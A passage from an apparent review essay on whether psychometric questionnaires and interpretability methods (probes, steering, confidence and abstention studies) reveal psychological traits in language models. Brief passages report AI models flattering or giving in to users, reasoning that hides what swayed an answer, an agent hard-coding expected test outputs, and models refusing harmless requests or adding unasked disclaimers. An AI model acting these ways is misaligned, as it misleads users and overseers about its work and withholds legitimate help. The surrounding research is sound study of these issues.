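In people, a region near the back of the right side of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence of machinery specialised for thinking about minds, though some dispute this. Sahin and colleagues found no such machinery in the LLMs, which is evidence against the same-cause assumption, but only for two fairly small models and very regular stories. Their method may have missed parts that are specific to beliefs. Nor does the result show that the models used a trick, since the task requires noticing that Sally's information is out of date. But a mechanism that handles Sally's belief like an old photograph would not obviously help a model work out what she wants. Sahin and colleagues expect it to help with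 other theory-of-mind tests only where success depends on noticing that two states of affairs no longer match.

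## Personality and attitude questionnaires given to language models

Personality questionnaires have no right answers, unlike tests of false-belief understanding. Respondents rate statements such as "I worry about things", often on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers have given such questionnaires to dozens of LLMs and reported that the models are agreeable, calm or, in a few cases, sadistic.

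### From answers to a trait score

Psychologists call each statement an item, and usually score a trait by averaging a respondent's answers to all the items meant to measure it. Someone high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, should agree with "I worry about things" but disagree with "I keep my cool". Items like the second are reverse-keyed, and the scorer flips the answers to them before averaging, so that 1 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 1.

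The average is meaningful only if the items measure the same thing. People who say they usually make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends as soon as they arrive somewhere new. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables, or factors, that would explain such correlations. The best-known result in people is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

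A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. One common measure, Cronbach's alpha, is higher when the items correlate more strongly, and psychologists usually want it above 0.7. They also check validity by testing whether the expected factors appear, scores correlate with other tests as theory predicts, and scores predict what respondents do.

Answers can be consistent for the wrong reason, since a respondent who agrees with everything is very consistent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from this kind of response bias with a simple equation:

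answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is random error. The key k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a five-point scale, a worrier with no bias (θ = 4, b = 0) should answer 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". An average respondent who tends to agree (θ = 3, b = 1) should answer 4 to both, so the two respondents should differ only on the second item.

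Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 LLMs and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, average answers to the ordinary and reverse-keyed neuroticism items correlated at −0.82, as expected if the trait drives the answers. Among LLMs, the correlation was +0.68. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. Some models favoured the top of the scale and others the bottom, so a trained tendency to agree can't fully explain the bias. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the others, but more biased than the average person.

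Response bias can make a test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues also used 24 tests of attitudes to risk, and across all 29 scales, the higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the LLMs' answers appeared (a correlation of −0.95). Alpha, which measures this consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, and fell to around zero or below on balanced ones. A high alpha on a scale with few or no reverse-keyed items is therefore very weak evidence that an LLM has a trait.

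### When the same score means different things

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if the same score means the same level of the trait in both. This is the equivalence assumption in statistical form. The usual factor model for a single item is:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η is the level of the trait. The loading λ is how much the answer changes for each unit of the trait, the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is 0, and ε is error.

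Suppose a researcher measures neuroticism with the two items above, after reverse-scoring the second, and sets η at 0 for the average person. Both items have an intercept of 3 and, in people, a loading of 1. In LLMs, the loading of "I keep my cool" is only 0.2, perhaps because developers train assistants to describe themselves as calm whatever else they say.

| | Loadings | Level of the trait (η) | Expected answers | Score |
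|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 and 3.8 | 3.8 |
| An LLM | 1 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 and 3.2 | 3.6 |

The person gets the higher score, although the LLM has more of the trait. Interpreting the LLM's 3.6 by human standards would put its neuroticism at 0.6 instead of 1. Training an LLM to be calm would probably lower the intercept too. If the intercept of the second item were 2 for LLMs, the LLM's score would drop to 3.1, barely above the average person's.

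Psychologists test invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items go with the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Lin argues that researchers need scalar invariance before they compare the average scores of people and LLMs. For answers on a short scale, the usual equivalent of scalar invariance is threshold invariance, which requires respondents in both groups to move from one option to the next at the same level of the trait.

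The example also relies on the existence assumption, since η has to refer to something in the LLM.

### Whether human factors reappear

Before comparing loadings, researchers must find the same factors in both groups. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) looked for them in the answers of 365 people and in about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. They used a 60-item questionnaire covering six personality traits and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. To get different answers from the same model, they varied its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its output.

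The human answers to the first questionnaire produced seven factors instead of six, but most items grouped as expected. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which is what response bias would produce. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which made factor analysis impossible. None of the models' answers on the dark traits were suitable for factor analysis.

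On average, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting what one feels entitled to. But these scores correlated positively with its scores on honesty and humility (about 0.4), whereas in people the correlations were negative (−0.33 and −0.37). It is more plausible that the test doesn't work on GPT-3.5 than that the model is both unusually sadistic and unusually humble.

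These results don't rule out that LLMs have personalities. The human factors describe differences between people, but 400 answers from one model are in some ways more like one person answering 400 times. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population and acknowledged that this may be wrong.

Another way to get varied answers is to give the model personas, short descriptions of people for it to play. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used personas and reported that, in two of the best models, over 72% of items loaded on the expected human factor. The researchers thought their artificial sample was unsuitable for conventional factor analysis, so they offered the figure only as exploratory. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) did not recover the Big Five from OpenAI models with personas. The items had lower loadings than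 in people, and the factors overlapped more. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* used another version of the questionnaire and also failed to find the five dimensions.

*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported much more favourable results, though its survey measured consumer attitudes rather than personality. The 13 items covered how useful and easy to use respondents found Amazon's product recommendations, and whether they intended to keep buying from Amazon. Li and colleagues collected 500 sets of answers from each of four models and compared them with those of 248 people. In GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, every item had a loading of at least 0.75 on the expected factor, much as in people. LLaMA-2 did worse. Usefulness and ease of use together explained 59.9% of the variation in intention to buy among people, 44.3% in GPT-4o and 18.4%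 in GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues concluded that the models generally met all their criteria for validity.

Their method may have produced much of this consistency. They gave each model one question with a randomly chosen answer, then asked the rest in random order, showing it all the previous answers each time. A model that just continued the pattern would give similar answers to similar items. They also tested predictive validity by predicting some answers from others in the same survey, not by predicting the models' behaviour. The pattern also differed somewhat from the human one. Ease of use affected people's intentions more than usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), but usefulness had the larger effect in all four models.

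None of these models shops at Amazon or has any buying intentions, but their answers had nearly the same structure as human answers. So, as Borsboom's condition on validity would suggest, good factor loadings can't establish that a trait exists. The survey does show that the models had learned which opinions usually go together.

### Whose score it is

People who fill in a questionnaire are usually describing themselves, but an LLM's score could describe the trained network, the assistant character that the network presents, or only the model's response to one prompt.

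Some evidence suggests that the personality profile belongs to the character the model plays. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with the assistants developers had made from them. The assistants described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and on most traits their answers varied less between runs. The more stable profile therefore came with the training that creates the character. But the profile also changes when a prompt assigns a different character. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models reported much higher agreeableness.

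A model's answers may also depend on what sort of thing it presents itself as. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 LLMs without specifying whether to answer as an AI or as a person. A single dimension, which Plisiecki and colleagues call the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores, although the questionnaires covered topics as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. Models high on this dimension were more inclined to agree with statements about inner experience and less inclined to give socially desirable answers.

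They then asked the models to answer as a typical human. This reduced disagreement between the models mainly on the items that had separated them along this dimension. Two LLMs with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in how willing they are to claim feelings. This explanation is only partial, because human ratings of the items' content explained just 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension. The company that made a model didn't determine its position on the dimension, since GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

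The evidence a researcher needs depends on whether the subject is a persona, the assistant character or the network itself. *GenPT* (2026) defines the subject as a model playing a specified persona, and counts a test as accurate if it recovers the traits in the persona's description. This gives researchers a correct answer to check against, but it measures how well the model plays the part. A claim about the assistant character requires consistent results across many conversations with that character. A claim about the network would require a trait that stays constant when the character changes, and self-reported agreeableness changes with the character.

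### Whether scores predict conduct

Defenders can set these puzzles aside if the scores make useful predictions. An insurer can benefit from a conscientiousness test that predicts accidents without knowing what conscientiousness is. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that people's Big Five scores predict how long they live, whether they divorce and what jobs they get. If an LLM's scores predicted its behaviour, they would support the claim that it has personality traits.

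Han and colleagues tested whether the traits that 12 assistant models reported in questionnaires matched their behaviour on tasks. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether a model associates names from different social groups with good or bad words, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest models matched the human direction more often, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance. Telling models to be agreeable raised the agreeableness they reported but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

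This test may have been too hard, because even in people the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also used statements about the particular task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They tested 11 models, varying settings such as temperature, to see whether changes in a model's self-reports went with changes in its behaviour. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the task statements and behaviour was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and giving in to the user, about as high as in people. Big Five scores predicted almost none of the models' behaviour.

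A model that answers a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation can see its answers, so it may simply be acting consistently with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the answers no longer predicted whether models would give in to the user, but they still predicted bias against social groups. This is because the models' bias was nearly identical from one conversation to the next, while their tendency to give in was so unstable that no questionnaire could predict it.

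The surviving link was also the opposite of what the models' answers would suggest. In the shared conversations, the more strongly a model stated that it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were (a correlation of −0.59). A researcher could still use such a relationship for prediction, but only by treating a stronger stated intention to avoid bias as a sign of more stereotyped associations.

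Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar reversal when they compared different models. They gave 17 LLMs established scales of sexism, racism and moral values. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many models' answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. Scores on different scales were related as theory predicts. For example, sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47.

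The scales looked less valid when Jung and colleagues compared the scores with the models' behaviour. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations, and moral scores predicted advice weakly at best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. This may be because a blunt statement about women triggers a trained refusal to endorse prejudice and a request for a letter doesn't. The tasks also need validating, since a count of stereotyped words is only a rough measure of sexism. The correlations are imprecise because so few models were tested.

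The problem may be that these questionnaires measure traits borrowed from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things LLMs do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and their answers produced five factors that reappeared when he split the data in half. He then had 151 people and three LLMs judge the models' replies to ordinary requests.

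| Factor | Correlation of self-report with people's ratings | Correlation of people's ratings with LLM judges' |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

People and LLM judges largely agreed about how guarded each model was, so the models differed in a way that observers could see, but their self-reports didn't match these ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it much more guarded. Self-reports matched ratings somewhat better for verbosity, though they hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. With 25 models, each correlation is uncertain, but the average correlation of 0.09 makes a strong overall link very unlikely. Contreras avoided the objection about human traits, and most of the gap between self-reports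 and observed behaviour remained.

### Why questionnaires are more exposed than performance tasks

An LLM that keeps getting new sums right is adding, which is what an addition test measures. But an LLM can agree with "I worry about things" without worrying, so its answer is evidence of worry only if the existence and same-cause assumptions hold.

Questionnaires also make imitation easy, because their items reveal what they measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote items to make the trait or value less obvious, and eight LLMs then answered less consistently. They also ranked each model's traits and values in two ways, by its questionnaire answers and by the probability it assigned to replies to real users' requests, which earlier research had linked to particular traits and values. Two questionnaires on the same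 subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality, but the questionnaire rankings correlated with the reply rankings at only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores did predict which of the replies they identified with, so the mismatch wasn't simply due to unsuitable replies.

Replacing self-reports with choices doesn't by itself remove response bias. Meyer and colleagues found the same bias when models chose between gambles, where a model may prefer whichever gamble is labelled "B". Arithmetic questions are less vulnerable than choices between gambles because they have right answers that don't depend on the respondent's preferences.

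## Evidence from inside the network

An LLM can agree that it worries without worrying, and asking it more questions about worry won't rule that out. But researchers who have a network's weights can also record every activation (the number that a node passes on) and change any of them while the network runs. Mechanistic interpretability uses these activations, and the computations that produce them, to explain the network's behaviour. It might provide a reason, independent of the behavioural evidence, to think that the network has a psychological property. Researchers would have to find an internal state that plays the right part in the network's behaviour, and then justify giving that state a psychological name.

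### Probes and the search for truth

Much of this research concerns belief. To believe something is to take it to be true, so researchers have asked whether an LLM's activations differ between true and false sentences. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations, which works as follows:

1. Researchers label a set of sentences as true or false. Friedman and Duede give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary".
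2. They run each sentence through the LLM and record the activations in one layer.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, without access to the sentences.
4. They test the probe on sentences that it wasn't trained on.

A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "true" if the total is high enough. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers with a successful probe often say they have found a "truth direction".

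In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect truth in affirmative sentences and got good results. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that these probes did poorly on sentences containing "not". A probe that detected truth should also have worked on "Russia is not smaller than Hungary", so these probes must have detected something that accompanies truth only in affirmative sentences.

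Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests what went wrong. They found that LLMs represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false sentences in the same way whether the sentences are affirmative or negated. The other also separates them, but its sign flips for negated sentences. The table shows a simplified case in which the two signals are equally strong.

| Sentence | True? | General signal | Signal that flips | Sum |
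|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican | Yes | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Russia is not smaller than Hungary | Yes | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican | No | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences could add the signals and classify both correctly. For the negated sentences the sum is zero, so the probe would do no better than chance, and if the flipping signal were stronger, it would label them backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence makes the probe rely on the general signal, which Bürger and colleagues found also works for new statements and unfamiliar topics. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark likewise reported that, in large enough LLMs, truth directions found with one set of sentences also work on others.

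### Causal interventions

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the network may never use. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as an example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the list of moves determines the position on the board, so even if the network had stored only the moves, a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could have computed the position.

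A causal intervention can test whether a network uses the information that probes find. Li and colleagues gave the network a list of moves and, partway through its computation, changed its activations so that they represented a square as having the other colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. The network was therefore using the information that the probes had found. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark could make an LLM treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false, by changing its activations along the truth direction.

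### From representations to beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein use such results to argue that LLMs represent the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that LLMs meet all of them:

- Internal states carry information about the world, as probes show.
- Those states affect what the system does, as interventions show.
- They take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, activates possible rhymes before it writes the line that will end in one of them.
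- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. In models trained only on text, the relations between colour words partly match people's judgements of how similar the colours look.
- They arose through a process of selection, which for an LLM is training.

This is a strong case for representation, but Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether LLMs have beliefs. Beliefs must also combine with desires to guide action, and an LLM's behaviour can change when a user merely rewords a question. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to LLMs, and suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the answers, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs support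 from inside the network, because behaviour can't refute it if every inconsistency can be explained as a lie.

They expect philosophers who define beliefs by internal states to settle the question more easily than those who, like Dennett, define them by behaviour, because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief. Such states should generally be true where we would expect the system to get things right (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across topics (uniformity) and guide what the system does (use). Friedman and Duede think the later truth probes suggest accuracy and uniformity, but report that the evidence for use is unclear. Researchers can alter an LLM's activations to change its verdict on whether a sentence is true, but that doesn't establish that such verdicts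 normally guide what it writes.

### Whether the circle returns

A critic can object that the psychological interpretation in this research still comes from outside the network. People supply the labels "true" and "false", the four requirements describe human beliefs, and researchers check the last requirement by observing the LLM's behaviour. If researchers need internal evidence to support a psychological interpretation of behaviour, but need behaviour to decide which psychological term fits the internal evidence, neither seems to provide independent support.

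The objection is only partly right. A proposed truth direction can fail a requirement that researchers have set in advance, as the early probes did with negation. If a direction met all four requirements, even a doubter would have reason to accept that the LLM has a state that meets them, but could still deny that this is enough for belief.

Friedman and Duede give two reasons for such doubt. One is that the same labels can fit several concepts. In a list of uncontroversial facts, "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to the same sentences, so a probe trained on the list could have learned to detect either. The choice of concept mattered even for Othello-GPT, where Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes recovered the board state much better when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, than when they were "black" and "white".

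Their other reason is that the state might be acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent and plan the whole defence around it, while having no idea whether it is true. Like beliefs, acceptances affect behaviour, fit together to some degree and occur across many subjects, so a state could meet most of the requirements for belief and still be an acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the practical stakes while keeping the evidence the same, because acceptances vary with the stakes, whereas beliefs respond to evidence. A probe trained on a fixed list of sentences can't detect this difference.

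Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study behaviour across many contexts. Their example comes from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that signals from prey cover a much smaller area. When they applied signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

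Behaviour in varied contexts doesn't necessarily distinguish belief from acceptance either. Friedman and Duede recommend a study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked LLMs for opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, and then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the LLMs had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices changed. New beliefs or new acceptances could explain this equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Recording activations during that experiment could show whether the supposed truth direction changes with the evidence, the stakes or both. Friedman and Duede's objection is therefore a good reason to redesign the research on probes, but not to abandon it.

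### What behaviour can show about process

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, takes the more radical position that behaviour alone can never support claims about process. Several mechanisms, including reasoning, memory and shortcuts, could have produced any given output. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which one did, and Konigsberg thinks better benchmarks couldn't change this.

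Konigsberg's examples support a narrower claim. In one, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and LLMs' accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. He counts this as evidence about process, although the researchers observed only questions and answers. He also praises a behavioural experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler that supports a claim about process. They showed people two drawings of block structures and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. Response times rose steadily with the angle between the drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as they would if people were turning one object in their minds to match the other.

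Konigsberg shows that we can't infer a process from a score. A well-designed experiment rules out some possible mechanisms but seldom leaves just one. In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson argued that some rival theories of mental images predict exactly the same behaviour. When theories do this, we can choose between them only with evidence from inside the system.

An LLM's written reasoning doesn't count as evidence from inside the network, because it is also output. Konigsberg describes experiments in which the prompt suggested that a professor favoured a particular answer. The suggestion influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

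Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, seem to disagree with Konigsberg, but they object to much the same practice, judging AI agents by results alone. Two agents might both get a program to pass its tests, one by fixing the bug and the other by writing in the expected answers for the failed cases. Their scores would be the same, but anyone who examined the changes could see the difference. They want tests that give different results whenever agents differ in a property that matters, such as their strategy, and they regard interpretability as complementary to such tests.

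One approach is to treat psychological properties as properties of an agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in each situation. Two agents that would act identically in every situation therefore have the same psychological properties, however different they are inside. The approach is well suited to trait claims, which are about dispositions, but it can't settle a process claim when the rival processes would lead to the same actions.

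### Levels of analysis

Several researchers have proposed combining the two kinds of evidence, using a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. He distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. For a cash register, the computational level is what it does, which is to add numbers. The algorithmic level is how it adds them, for instance by adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as cogs or circuits.

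*Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places behavioural experiments mainly at the algorithmic level. In one of its examples, models that process images as well as text easily found an object with a unique feature. When only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, identified the target, the models did worse as the number of other objects grew. They also attached features to the wrong objects, more often when the objects had more features in common. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once. Ku and colleagues infer that the models also process the objects in parallel, using separate representations of features that get mixed up. This is better evidence of process than an overall score would be, because the link between shared features and errors is a specific prediction.

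Another of their examples is weaker. GPT-3 judged musical notes an octave apart to be especially similar, so its judgements had the same structure as people's. They almost certainly had a different origin, because people hear the resemblance, while GPT-3 had never heard a note and could have learned about octaves from writing on music.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, put behavioural studies at the computational level instead. They assign sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to the algorithmic level, while Ku and colleagues assign them to implementation. The disagreement matters little, because a level describes a question, and one method can help answer questions at more than one level. But answers at different levels have to fit together. For example, experiments on hearing in the 1930s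 established that people locate a sound partly by the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Physiologists then knew what to look for, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an arrangement of nerve cells that could measure the difference.

He and colleagues recommend the same order for networks, which means carefully describing a behaviour such as deception before searching for the circuit behind it. But they acknowledge that this approach can build in assumptions. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has argued that others in his field should stop looking for the brain's version of everyday notions like "memory". He would first document what neurons do and then ask what functions they could serve.

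### Trying the methods on systems that people understand

Starting with the hardware can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand the chip completely, so anyone can check the conclusions. In a simulation, they removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three old video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game.

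Each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, and one game happened to need an operation that the others didn't. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like these might wrongly conclude that they were specialised for that game, like the "Donkey Kong transistor" that Jonas and Kording joke about. Removing a part can show that a behaviour depends on it without showing what the part does. The intervention on Othello-GPT was more informative because researchers changed the network's representation of a particular square and correctly predicted how its moves would change.

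Jonas and Kording recommend trying a method on a system with known workings before trusting it on the brain. The same advice applies to psychological tests of networks. Taylor and Taylor ran such a trial on an image classifier, and correctly inferred from response times alone that it had five stopping points.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe research that provides another, though that wasn't its purpose. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it got new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues examined the network and found that it had first memorised the sums and then developed a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them as rotations.

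In this case, someone who had only the answers could have told memory from calculation by setting new sums, the standard control for memorisation. But the general method developed gradually, while the network was still failing most new sums, so for part of the training this test would have missed a competence that was already forming. Trials like this could show how often networks with and without a given mechanism pass a test, which are the figures needed to apply Bayes' rule. They are harder to arrange for richer constructs such as theory of mind, since nobody knows how to build two networks that differ only in whether they have one.

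### Confidence and the decision not to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural experiment with an intervention to test whether LLMs use their confidence in an answer to decide whether to give it. The idea came from experiments in which animals can take a test or decline it.

They began by giving GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right on a separate set of questions. For the second, verbal measure, they showed the model its answer in a separate run and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

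They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>C</sub> × confidence + β<sub>D</sub> × difficulty

The β values are estimated from the data. For example, if β<sub>0</sub> is 4, β<sub>C</sub> is −8 and difficulty has no effect, a model with a confidence of 0.5 is equally likely to answer or abstain, while one with a confidence of 0.3 abstains 83% of the time and one with 0.7 only 17%. In the real data, confidence had about ten times as much effect as alternatives such as the subject of the question. Verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the first measure, although it was worse at distinguishing right answers from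 wrong ones.

A correlation like this could arise without the model using its confidence, so the researchers intervened on Gemma, the only one of the four models whose activations they altered. They chose 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. They subtracted its average activations on the weak-preference questions from its average activations on the strong-preference ones, and added a small multiple of the difference to its activations as it handled new questions. Steering Gemma towards high confidence made it abstain less often, and steering it the other way made it abstain more. In a final experiment, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the models used their confidence to do so.

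Kumaran and colleagues selected the 50 questions partly by how inclined Gemma was to abstain, so adding the difference may have changed that inclination directly, whatever Gemma's confidence in its answer. They report that steering worked mainly by moving probability from the fifth option to the real answers, but this doesn't settle whether confidence changed. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it could hardly have abstained less often in any other way. The behavioural results are less open to this objection, because the researchers measured confidence before the models had any option to abstain. The behavioural results and the intervention together make a good case that something inside Gemma controls abstention, and a weaker one that it is confidence.

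A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), avoids part of this problem by starting from verbal confidence. It isolated the part of Gemma 4 31B's activation pattern for verbal confidence that was unrelated to the model's answer probabilities. Steering that part towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

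The models' reported confidence was more closely related to whether they would commit to an answer than to whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues define confidence as an estimate of the probability of being correct, so "confidence" may be the wrong word for this state. A readiness to commit to an answer sounds more like Bratman's acceptance than like belief. The intervention showed that the state affects what the model does, but researchers had to compare the model's reports with its choices and accuracy to find out what to call it.
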